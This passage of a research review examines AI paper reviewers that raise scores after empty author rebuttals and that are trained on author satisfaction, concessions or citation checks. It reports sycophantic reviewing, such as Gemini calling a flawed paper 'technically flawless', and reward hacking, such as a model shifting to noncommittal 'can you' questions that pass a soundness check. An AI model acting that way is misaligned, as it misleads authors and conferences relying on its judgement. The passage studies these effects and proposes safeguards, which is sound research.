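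None of these evaluations measures how much a paper's score changes after a sound reply and after an empty one. An experiment could do this by inserting a known error into a paper and giving the reviewer model a reply that either corrects the error or denies it. A third group, in which the model rescores the paper without a reply, would be the control that Wang and colleagues lacked.

### How human reviewers respond

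Human reviewers usually don't change their scores after rebuttals. ICLR's public records show only the final scores, so Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues archived the scores from before and after the rebuttal period for about 73,000 reviews in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025). *From peer review nuances to best practices* (Lu, 2026) similarly analyzes 3,006 reviews from EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference. The two older figures come from conference analyses cited in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023).

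| Conference | Reviews whose score changed |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2016 | 9.8% |
| ACL 2018 | 13% |
| ICLR 2024 | 19% (17% up, 1% down) |
| ICLR 2025 | 25% (23% up, 1% down) |
| EMNLP 2025 | 29.7% |

The EMNLP rate is high partly because its reviewers can change a score by half a point. Half-point changes occurred in 24.2% of reviews, and about two-thirds of these changes crossed a boundary between recommendations. At ICLR the possible ratings were 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so the smallest change was a whole point.

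The average ICLR 2025 rating rose by 0.37 points, from 4.78 to 5.15, which is slightly less than the gain Gemini 2.5 gave to empty replies. But fewer than a quarter of the human scores rose, and those that did gained 1.7 points on average, whereas most of the models' scores rose by a little. ICLR's coarse scale explains some of the difference. The human reviewers also read real replies, many of which contained evidence.

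Data on human reviewers also provide a rough version of the missing control, because some authors don't reply. Kargaran and colleagues' participation figures for ICLR 2025 imply that about 30% of scores rose when the authors took part in the discussion and about 4% when they didn't. Much of that gap may come from authors giving up on papers with hopeless scores, but the 4% suggests that few human scores rise without a reply. Some of those that do probably rise because reviewers read the other reviews, since Kargaran and colleagues saw many scores change within an hour of the reviews' release.

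The best predictors of a score change were the reviewer's initial score and the average score from the other reviewers. Low scores tended to rise, especially when the other reviewers had been more positive. The content of the reply mattered less. In a sample of 4,000 papers, a language model labelled the authors' strategies, and a statistical model estimated each strategy's association with score changes. Replies that clarified a point with evidence were associated with increases, and vague or generic defences with unchanged scores. Bare agreement or disagreement was associated with increases almost as strongly as evidence was. Human reviewers may therefore also give some credit to empty replies, although these estimates varied a lot between runs.

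These are only associations, and researchers with better papers can probably supply better evidence. *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement* (Louis, Vanleke and colleagues, 2026) makes the same general point, that a score change mixes the effect of the reply with the initial score, the other reviewers' opinions, the reviewer's confidence and the discussion. *Paper Copilot* (2025) found that scores at ICLR 2025 rose clearly for papers that became oral or spotlight presentations and hardly at all for rejected ones. This comparison is partly circular, because some papers earned those presentations through their higher scores, so it is limited evidence that human reviewers were more discerning than the models tested by Wang and colleagues.

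Liu and colleagues avoided these problems by running a randomized trial to test whether reviewers anchor, that is, stay too close to their first score after learning that it was wrong. They invented a paper about detecting untrustworthy products in online shops and recruited 108 computer scientists, all doctoral students or PhD holders, to review it. Half saw an animated chart that showed an improvement of 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The other half saw the chart frozen on its first frame, which showed an improvement of only 0.02 points. After the second group submitted their reviews, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, showed them the working chart and let them revise their scores.

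The average overall score in the frozen-chart group rose from 5.52 to 5.91 out of 10, compared with 6.04 in the group that had seen the working chart from the start. The remaining gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.61). The gap closed completely for evaluation quality, the category that the chart affected most (2.39 against 2.35 out of 4). This happened even though only 28% of the reviewers changed their overall score, so a low rate of change doesn't prove that reviewers are stubborn.

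The trial is too small to rule out anchoring, since its 95% interval for the remaining difference in overall scores includes a gap as large as the original one. It also tested only a sound correction, not an empty reply, so it covers the half of *G* that Wang and colleagues left out, but for people instead of models. Combining the two halves wouldn't give a valid estimate of *G* for either people or models.

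### Safeguards

A conference could allow the reviewer model to change a score only if it cites evidence for the change. For each objection, the model would quote the new result, the passage in the paper or the outside source that answers it, and explain how it does so. Software could check that the quotation exists. The rule has to allow evidence already in the paper, so that authors can correct a reviewer who missed something.

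Some systems already have rules of this kind. In *DIAGPaper* (2026), a model playing the author can defeat a criticism only with substantial evidence from the paper that the reviewer model can't counter. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) represents a review exchange as a graph of claims, evidence and arguments. In its example, a claim lacks data on how much the results vary, and it becomes justified only once the authors supply both the data and an argument that uses it. This single example doesn't test the rule against empty replies.

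A model required to give a specific quotation for each objection before raising its score could still quote something irrelevant or accept a weaker experiment than the one requested. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li and colleagues used a strict prompt with a more general version of this rule, telling models to start from "reject" and raise the rating only for concrete evidence. They applied the prompt to papers, not rebuttals, so their results can't show whether requiring a quotation for each objection would stop empty replies from raising scores.

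Another option is to give a second model the paper, the objection and a neutral restatement of the reply, and have it judge whether the reply resolves the objection. This model wouldn't see the authors' tone or have its own review to defend or abandon. Kim and Khashabi's comparison comes closest to testing this, since models gave in less often when they judged two answers side by side.

Removing the tone may contribute little to this benefit, because plain explanations misled the multimodal judges as much as persuasive ones did. Restating the reply could also lose a detail that makes it convincing. *Paper2Rebuttal* (2026), which describes a system that helps authors write replies, scores a reply's relevance, argument and communication separately. A less drastic approach would be to have the judge read the original text, score it in this way and ignore the communication score.

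Fixing the first score is the only one of these safeguards guaranteed to stop an empty reply from raising the score. It also stops a sound reply from raising it, so *G* is zero, which is a loss when the first review contains a mistake. A conference could limit this loss by keeping the model's score fixed and passing the rebuttal to the area chair, who can decide whether the model's objection still stands.

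Wang and colleagues propose a looser version, in which the system records every score change and sends a paper to a human when the total exceeds a threshold. This would flag deserved changes and miss undeserved ones, because a strong reply that overturns a serious objection should move the score a long way, while the empty replies in their own experiment moved it by about half a point. They also suggest adding some randomness to the model's responses, which might make repeated attempts at persuasion harder to plan but wouldn't remove an average upward shift. Sahu and colleagues suggest calibration instructions or adversarial prompts for the rebuttal stage. Neither group tested its suggestions.

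## Training reviewers on author satisfaction and author responses

The models that raised their scores after empty replies are general-purpose. Developers also train models specifically to review papers, and some use authors' reactions in the training. ICLR publishes its reviews and the authors' replies on the website OpenReview, which gives developers a large, free record of which criticisms authors accepted. A developer can turn that record into a reward signal, the number that training teaches a model to increase.

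Training a reviewer model on author feedback has some appeal, because a model that only imitates human reviews learns from the careless ones as well as the good ones, and authors usually know their paper better than anyone else. But authors also want their paper accepted, so the model could learn to please them instead of reviewing well.

### Three possible reward signals

The exchange between authors and reviewers provides at least three signals:

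| Signal | What it measures | How a model could raise it without reviewing better |
|---|---|---|
| Author ratings | how satisfied authors are with a review | recommend acceptance, soften criticism, write more |
| Concessions | whether authors agree with a criticism or promise to act on it | stick to small faults that are easy to admit and fix |
| Accepted rebuttals | whether the reviewer is satisfied with the authors' reply | give way to every reply, or raise only objections that are easy to answer |

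Author ratings usually cover a whole review, while a concession concerns one criticism, so an author who hates a review may still concede half of its points. The reviewer decides whether to accept a rebuttal, so a reviewer model trained on accepted rebuttals could raise its own reward just by agreeing. Models already give in too easily without this training, which makes accepted rebuttals the riskiest of the three signals for training a reviewer. None of the systems described below uses them.

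### How authors rate reviews

The best evidence on author ratings comes from *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023), in which volunteers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference rated reviews on a scale from 1 to 7. The 7,740 volunteers included 3,429 authors, who rated the reviews of their own papers. Authors gave higher ratings to reviews that scored their paper higher. Ratings from other reviewers and from meta-reviewers (the equivalent of area chairs) showed no strong trend of this kind.

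The team compared 418 matched pairs of reviews to test whether authors rated favourable reviews higher only because those reviews were better. In each pair, the same author had rated two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The longer review was at most 1.5 times the length of the shorter, and the two reviews' average ratings from people other than the authors were within a point of each other. Authors still rated the accepting review 1.41 points higher on average. An author had an 82% chance of preferring the accepting review, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

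The authors also rated reviews that recommended acceptance as better supported by evidence (by 1.28 points on a five-point scale) and more constructive (by 1.15 points). They had nothing to gain from rating these reviews higher, since the ratings affected neither the reviewers nor the papers.

Part of the gap may reflect real differences in quality. Outsiders judged the quality of the matched reviews, and they would miss some misreadings that an author can spot in a negative review. But authors have less reason to look for mistakes in praise, so even their expert knowledge would tend to count against critical reviews.

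Goldberg and colleagues also ran a randomized trial on review length. They padded ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 by repeating the summary, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the answers to multiple-choice questions. Each of 458 reviewers and meta-reviewers, none of whom had handled the paper, rated either the original or the padded version of one review. The average rating rose from 3.73 to 4.29. Among the separate criteria, the rating for coverage rose most, although the padded reviews covered nothing new.

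Having neutral readers rate the reviews would therefore remove most of the bias towards acceptance, but not the bias towards length. Author ratings are also noisy. Goldberg and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the ratings, in which review quality accounts for only about 31% of the variance in a single author's rating. The rest comes from how generous that author is in general (24%) and from variation specific to each rating (45%).

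### How training amplifies a bias

Training can turn a moderate bias in the ratings into a large change in behaviour. A common approach is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[r(y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

Here *y* is a review, *r(y)* is its reward, *p₀* is the model before training and *p* is the model during training. The KL term measures how different the two models' outputs are, and *β* sets how heavily that difference counts. The best possible solution is

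$$p^*(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The trained model's probability for each review is the old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a paper has a fatal flaw, and the model can write either a review that names the flaw, which the authors would rate 3, or a mild review, which they would rate 5.

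| | Names the fatal flaw | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 70% | 30% |
| Reward | 3 | 5 |
| Probability after training, *β* = 1 | 24% | 76% |
| Probability after training, *β* = 0.5 | 4% | 96% |

For *β* = 1, the weights are 0.7 × *e*³ ≈ 14.1 and 0.3 × *e*⁵ ≈ 44.5, so the first is 24% of their sum. The model can still identify the flaw, but training has made it mention the flaw less often, because reviews that do so receive lower rewards.

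The two-point difference is invented and is larger than the 1.41 points Goldberg and colleagues measured. With their figure, the critical review would end up at 36% for *β* = 1 and 12% for *β* = 0.5. These percentages depend on the units of reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving *β*. They also describe the end point of ideal training, and real training may stop well before it.

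*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses the same approach to calculate how much any behaviour changes. If *g(y)* is 1 for a flattering review and 0 for any other, the change in how often the model flatters is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{p_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{p_0}\!\left(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

So flattery becomes more common if the original model's flattering reviews have a higher average value of *e*^(*r*/*β*) than its other reviews. Because this is exponential, the highest rewards count far more than average ones. Suppose honest reviews always get a 4, while half of the flattering ones get a 1 and half get a 6. Honest reviews have the higher average, 4 against 3.5. But if the model starts out writing equal numbers of each, it ends up flattering 79% of the time with *β* = 1. Checking that authors prefer honest reviews on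 average is therefore not enough to show that training won't increase flattery.

The same problem can arise without training. If a system generates several reviews and shows the one with the highest predicted author rating, the review that names the fatal flaw appears only when none of them is mild. With four reviews, that happens 0.7⁴ = 24% of the time, the same as after training with *β* = 1.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites research in which language models became significantly more sycophantic during training on human feedback. It attributes this to people's ratings partly rewarding agreement. The model that predicts those ratings learns the association, and training then exploits it. This evidence comes from language models in general, not from those used to review papers.

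### Training on concessions

In *GOODPOINT*, Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained a reviewer on authors' concessions instead of ratings. They collected about 19,000 ICLR submissions from 2020 to 2026, with their reviews and the authors' replies. GPT-4.1 split the reviews into separate criticisms, matched each with the authors' reply and gave it two labels. The validity label records whether the authors agreed with the criticism or rebutted it, and the action label records what they said they would do about it. A criticism counts as successful if the authors agreed with it and either promised a revision or deferred the matter to future work.

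The team first trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to reproduce successful criticisms from 6,000 papers. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which gives a model pairs of outputs and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In some pairs, the better output contained more criticisms that authors had agreed with. In others, the better output was a successful criticism, and the worse one was a copy that GPT-5 mini had made generic, vague, factually wrong, trivial or blunt.

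The spoiled copies are an important safeguard because authors may happily concede a generic or trivial comment, and these pairs teach the model not to write one. The pairs on bluntness replace "constructive, hedged language" with blunt, dismissive or commanding wording. They discourage rudeness, but they may also discourage the model from saying plainly that a paper's main result is wrong.

Here are the main results. Predicted success is the share of criticisms that pass a quality filter and that a separate model predicts authors will accept and act on. Consensus match is the share of criticisms that match a successful criticism raised by several human reviewers. The last two columns come from 13 researchers who judged comments on their own papers.

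| Model | Predicted success | Consensus match | Authors agreed | Helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.0% | 6.9% | 41.5% | 2.25 |
| After the first step | 9.2% | 13.8% | – | – |
| After DPO | 14.7% | 9.3% | 58.1% | 2.77 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.9% | 12.8% | 72.3% | 3.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.8% | 13.0% | – | – |

The 13 researchers found the trained small model's comments significantly more specific and more helpful than the untrained version's. They also agreed with more of the trained model's comments, but with only 62 to 65 comments per model, that difference was not statistically significant.

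On the two automatic measures, DPO raised predicted success from 9.2% to 14.7% but lowered the consensus match from 13.8% to 9.3%. Mun and colleagues think DPO encourages useful criticisms that human reviewers didn't raise. However, the results would look much the same if the model had become better at making criticisms that authors concede and worse at finding what reviewers consider important. The consensus match fell less on the 2026 papers, which slightly favours Mun and colleagues' explanation.

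The quality filter requires each criticism to be as accurate, specific, important and constructive in tone as an average human one, according to GPT-5 mini. Mun and colleagues report that without this filter the models' comments looked surprisingly successful, possibly because of "spurious acceptance of generic feedback" by the model that predicts authors' responses. They used that model only for evaluation. Using it as a reward without the filter would probably train the reviewer to write generic comments.

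Two related systems use the replies differently. *RbtAct* (2026) also applies preference training, and favours comments that led authors to act. *ActReview* (2026) uses replies mainly as examples of what authors could do about a weakness, and trains the model to suggest such revisions. Its final training stage rewards suggestions according to a checklist written for each weakness. The model has less reason to avoid serious problems, because the weakness is identified before the model suggests a revision and the model isn't rewarded for the authors' agreement.

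### Is a concession good evidence?

A concession can hurt the authors, because their reply is public and the reviewer reads it before deciding whether to change the score. Authors who admit that an experiment lacks a control give the reviewer a reason to keep the score low. They would rather avoid this, so when they do concede a point, the criticism is probably right. They risk nothing by giving a flattering review a high rating, so a concession is the more credible signal.

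Language-model reviewers often complain that something is missing when the paper contains it, and authors are also good at catching this mistake. In Mun and colleagues' data, authors pointed to existing content in reply to about 3% of human criticisms. In the study with 13 researchers, they did so for 8% to 32% of the models' comments, depending on the model. A reward based on concessions should discourage this mistake.

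But many concessions take authors little effort. Adding a promised citation takes a few minutes, and deferring a problem to future work, which Mun and colleagues count as action, takes even less. Agreeing with reviewers may even help authors, since Kargaran and colleagues found a link between agreement and score increases.

If authors lose little by agreeing with criticisms, that would explain why they concede so much. In a test sample of 1,000 criticisms, they had agreed with 864. Labels that are nearly always positive give a model little information about which criticisms are good, and they are hard to verify. When two members of the team labelled the validity of 111 criticisms, they agreed on 87% of them, but Cohen's *κ*, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, was exactly 0. Each of them apparently labelled so many criticisms as valid that they would have agreed that often by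 chance. Mun and colleagues prefer a statistic that doesn't penalise lopsided labels, and it gives 0.75. Even so, the sample provides little evidence that people can reliably pick out the few criticisms that authors rejected.

The more serious problem is that authors may refuse to concede the most important criticisms. If a paper's main theorem is false, admitting it probably means rejection, so some authors will dispute even a correct criticism of it. The label then marks that criticism as invalid, and DPO can teach the model to avoid similar ones.

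The kinds of criticism that GoodPoint produced hint at this. Compared with the untrained model, DPO increased the rate of successful requests for more datasets, more ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) and missing citations. Successful criticisms of novelty, which authors can't fix by adding a citation or an experiment, fell by 100%. The evidence is weak, because novelty criticisms may have been rare to begin with and a model predicted which criticisms would succeed. Criticisms of theoretical soundness, which can also be fatal, rose slightly.

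### Has anyone shown the effect?

No known experiment has shown that author-based rewards make a paper reviewer more sycophantic. Goldberg and colleagues showed that author ratings are biased but didn't train a model, while Mun and colleagues trained a model but didn't test it for sycophancy. The prediction that these rewards would increase sycophancy is based on the formula and on what happens to language models in general. That is enough reason to take it seriously, but not enough to estimate the size of the effect.

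Flattering reviews exist. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) describe a conference they held in October 2025, where AI systems were the main authors and reviewers. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored all 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6, and human experts then reviewed the 79 with the best average scores.

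| Reviewer | Average score, all papers | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini described one paper as "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", but the human reviewer suspected its authors had either not finished the experiments or shown only the positive results. Bianchi and colleagues call reviews like Gemini's sycophantic.

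These reviews provide little evidence about the effects of author-based rewards, because the organisers didn't train the models. They wrote one set of instructions for all three and adjusted it until the scores tracked human scores on old ICLR papers. Training on human approval may have made Gemini generous, but the other two models have presumably had such training too, and GPT-5 was harsh. Gemini's scores might also come from a different standard for a 4, which would make it lenient without any tendency to please.

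A proper test would train three copies of the same model, one on author ratings, one on authors' concessions and one on independently checked criticisms. At several points during training, each copy would review papers with a planted fatal error. If author-based rewards cause sycophancy, the first two copies should name the error less often as training goes on, while the third should not. The experimenter could also give each copy sound and empty replies to its reviews and measure *G*, how much more it raises its score after a sound reply than after an empty one.

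### Correcting author-based rewards

Some of the bias could be removed before training. For author ratings, the simplest correction is to subtract the average bonus for recommending acceptance:

$$r_{\text{adjusted}} = r - b \times a$$

Here *a* is 1 if the review recommends acceptance and 0 if not, and *b* is the size of the bonus, such as 1.41 points. Suppose the mild review in the earlier example recommends acceptance. Its reward falls from 5 to 3.59, and the review that names the fatal flaw rises from 24% to 56% for *β* = 1, and from 4% to 42% for *β* = 0.5.

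Even after an average is subtracted, a model can still flatter the authors in a review that recommends rejection. Comparing only reviews of similar length could reduce the length bias, but it wouldn't prevent this flattery. Ratings from people other than the authors would help more, although they cost more to collect.

A reward for concessions could be weighted by how much each criticism matters. For example, someone other than the authors could rate a criticism's importance from 1 to 10, and the reward would be that rating multiplied by the chance that the authors concede the point.

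| Criticism | Chance that authors concede | Importance | Plain reward | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing citation | 95% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Main theorem is false | 30% | 10 | 0.30 | 3.0 |

The plain reward is about three times as large for the citation as for the theorem, and weighting reverses that ratio. Calling every small fault fatal wouldn't increase the model's reward, as long as the model doesn't set the importance weights itself.

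Authors may dispute a criticism because it is wrong or because it is devastating, so a developer shouldn't treat a dispute as proof of a bad criticism. It would be safer to leave disputed criticisms out of the training data, or to ask an independent expert who is right. For future work, Mun and colleagues suggest expert audits and checking what authors revised instead of what they promised to revise. Revisions are better evidence than promises, but they still favour criticisms of problems that authors can fix.

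If a developer does want to train on accepted rebuttals, they should reward the reviewer for raising its score after a sound reply and keeping it unchanged after an empty one. This requires replies whose quality is already known, such as ones that either correct or deny an error planted in the paper.

### Rewarding citations that exist

Other developers leave the authors' opinion out of the reward and check the review itself. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, trained one model to write reviews and another to write rebuttals. Both can search a database of about 593,000 computer-science papers. Their reward has four parts:

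$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{polar}} + r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{tool}} + r_{\text{cite}}$$

The first part uses a scoring model called POLAR-7B to measure how closely the text resembles the human review or rebuttal. The format part covers required sections and length, and the tool part rewards a moderate number of searches. The citation part checks that citations in the text match the reference list and that the model retrieved every paper listed, and it penalizes even one invented reference.

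The rebuttal-writing model is an example of how to avoid rewarding persuasion. Its reward doesn't depend on whether a reviewer gives in, so training doesn't reward it for sounding confident without evidence. Su and colleagues suggest training reviewer and author models against each other in future. If the author model's reward depended on changing the reviewer model's assessment, the developers would need another way to tell evidence from pressure.

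Training made the reviewer much less likely to invent references. Its score for avoiding them rose from −0.82 to 0.86 (higher is better), while GPT-5.2 scored −0.46. If a review scores +1 when it has no invented references and −1 otherwise, the share of reviews with none rose from about 9% to 93%.

The substance of the reviews improved much less. The reward rose by roughly 3.9 points during training, with about 3.4 coming from the two citation checks and only about 0.3 from closer resemblance to human reviews. When people compared the model's reviews with human-written ones, they preferred the model's 85% of the time, against 80% for the untrained version and 90% for GPT-5.2. So the training may have slightly strengthened a preference that already existed. These preferences could also partly reflect length or polish, since padding alone raised ratings in the trial by Goldberg and colleagues.

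The citation check confirms that the model retrieved a paper, but not that the paper supports the criticism, so the model could cite a real article on a similar topic and wrongly claim that it contains the same idea. Rewarding the model for writing reviews that resemble human ones also passes on whatever biases the human reviewers had, although Su and colleagues removed author names from the papers and left the ratings out of the training data.

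### Rewarding criticisms that are correct and important

Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *PaperCritic*, come closer to rewarding good reviewing directly. They describe author responses as noisy labels and instead judge whether each criticism is sound and substantive. A criticism is sound if its premises are correct, and substantive if it raises at least a moderate concern about one of the reviewed paper's main claims. Pointing out a missing citation would normally not count as substantive, even if the authors readily concede it.

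The team collected 23,215 criticisms of 989 ICLR papers, about 62% from human reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 classified 27% of them as both sound and substantive, 28% as sound but not substantive, and 45% as not clearly sound. On 226 of the criticisms, its judgements agreed with those of three human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.60 among the experts).

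Ryu and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to reproduce the good criticisms, and after that to maximize a reward that combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's criticisms that are sound and substantive. Recall is the share of the known good criticisms that the model finds. The reward is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

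A harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so the model can't do well by making one safe criticism or by listing every complaint it can think of. The team removed parts of the reward to see what would happen:

| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| Without recall | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| Without the soundness check | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
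| Without the substantiveness check | 52.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |

The model found only a tenth of the known problems when its reward left out recall, and about seven in eight of its criticisms failed the quality test without the soundness check. This is direct evidence that a reviewer model learns to neglect whatever its reward leaves out. A reward based on author feedback may leave out the problems that authors prefer not to hear about.

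The fully trained model scored higher than several much larger ones, including Claude Opus 5 (39.1) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (39.3). The lead over DeepSeek is uncertain, because its 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 12.6 points. The training also worked outside computer science, raising F1 from 22.7 to 58.7 on papers from Nature-family journals.

Ryu and colleagues also compared their method with DPO, citing Mun and colleagues for the approach, and DPO reached an F1 of only 17.1. But they trained the DPO model on their own labels for soundness and substantiveness, not on author responses. The comparison therefore supports their training method over DPO and doesn't show that authors provide worse labels.

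The method's reward depends heavily on a soundness check that is still unreliable. A small model did this check during training, and its judgements correlated only 0.41 with those of GPT-5.4. Replacing it with an even weaker checker cut the final F1 from 45.1 to 19.7.

The model also learned a style that suits the reward. The phrase "can you" appeared in none of its criticisms before the final stage of training and in 71.9% of them afterwards. A request such as "can you provide evidence for this?" is hard to judge unsound because it asserts very little. Criticisms with the phrase had a pass rate 15.5 percentage points higher on the soundness check. Some of these questions identify a real gap in the evidence. But a model that has found an error should say so, and rewarding it for never being wrong may teach it to ask a question instead.

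Human evidence for the improvement is limited. Seven experts each compared two reviews of one paper, and five preferred PaperCritic's to DeepSeek's. The model also does not assess novelty, clarity or general interest, which Ryu and colleagues left out because they are more subjective. These qualities are the hardest to check independently, so developers will be most tempted to rely on the opinions of authors or other readers to assess them.
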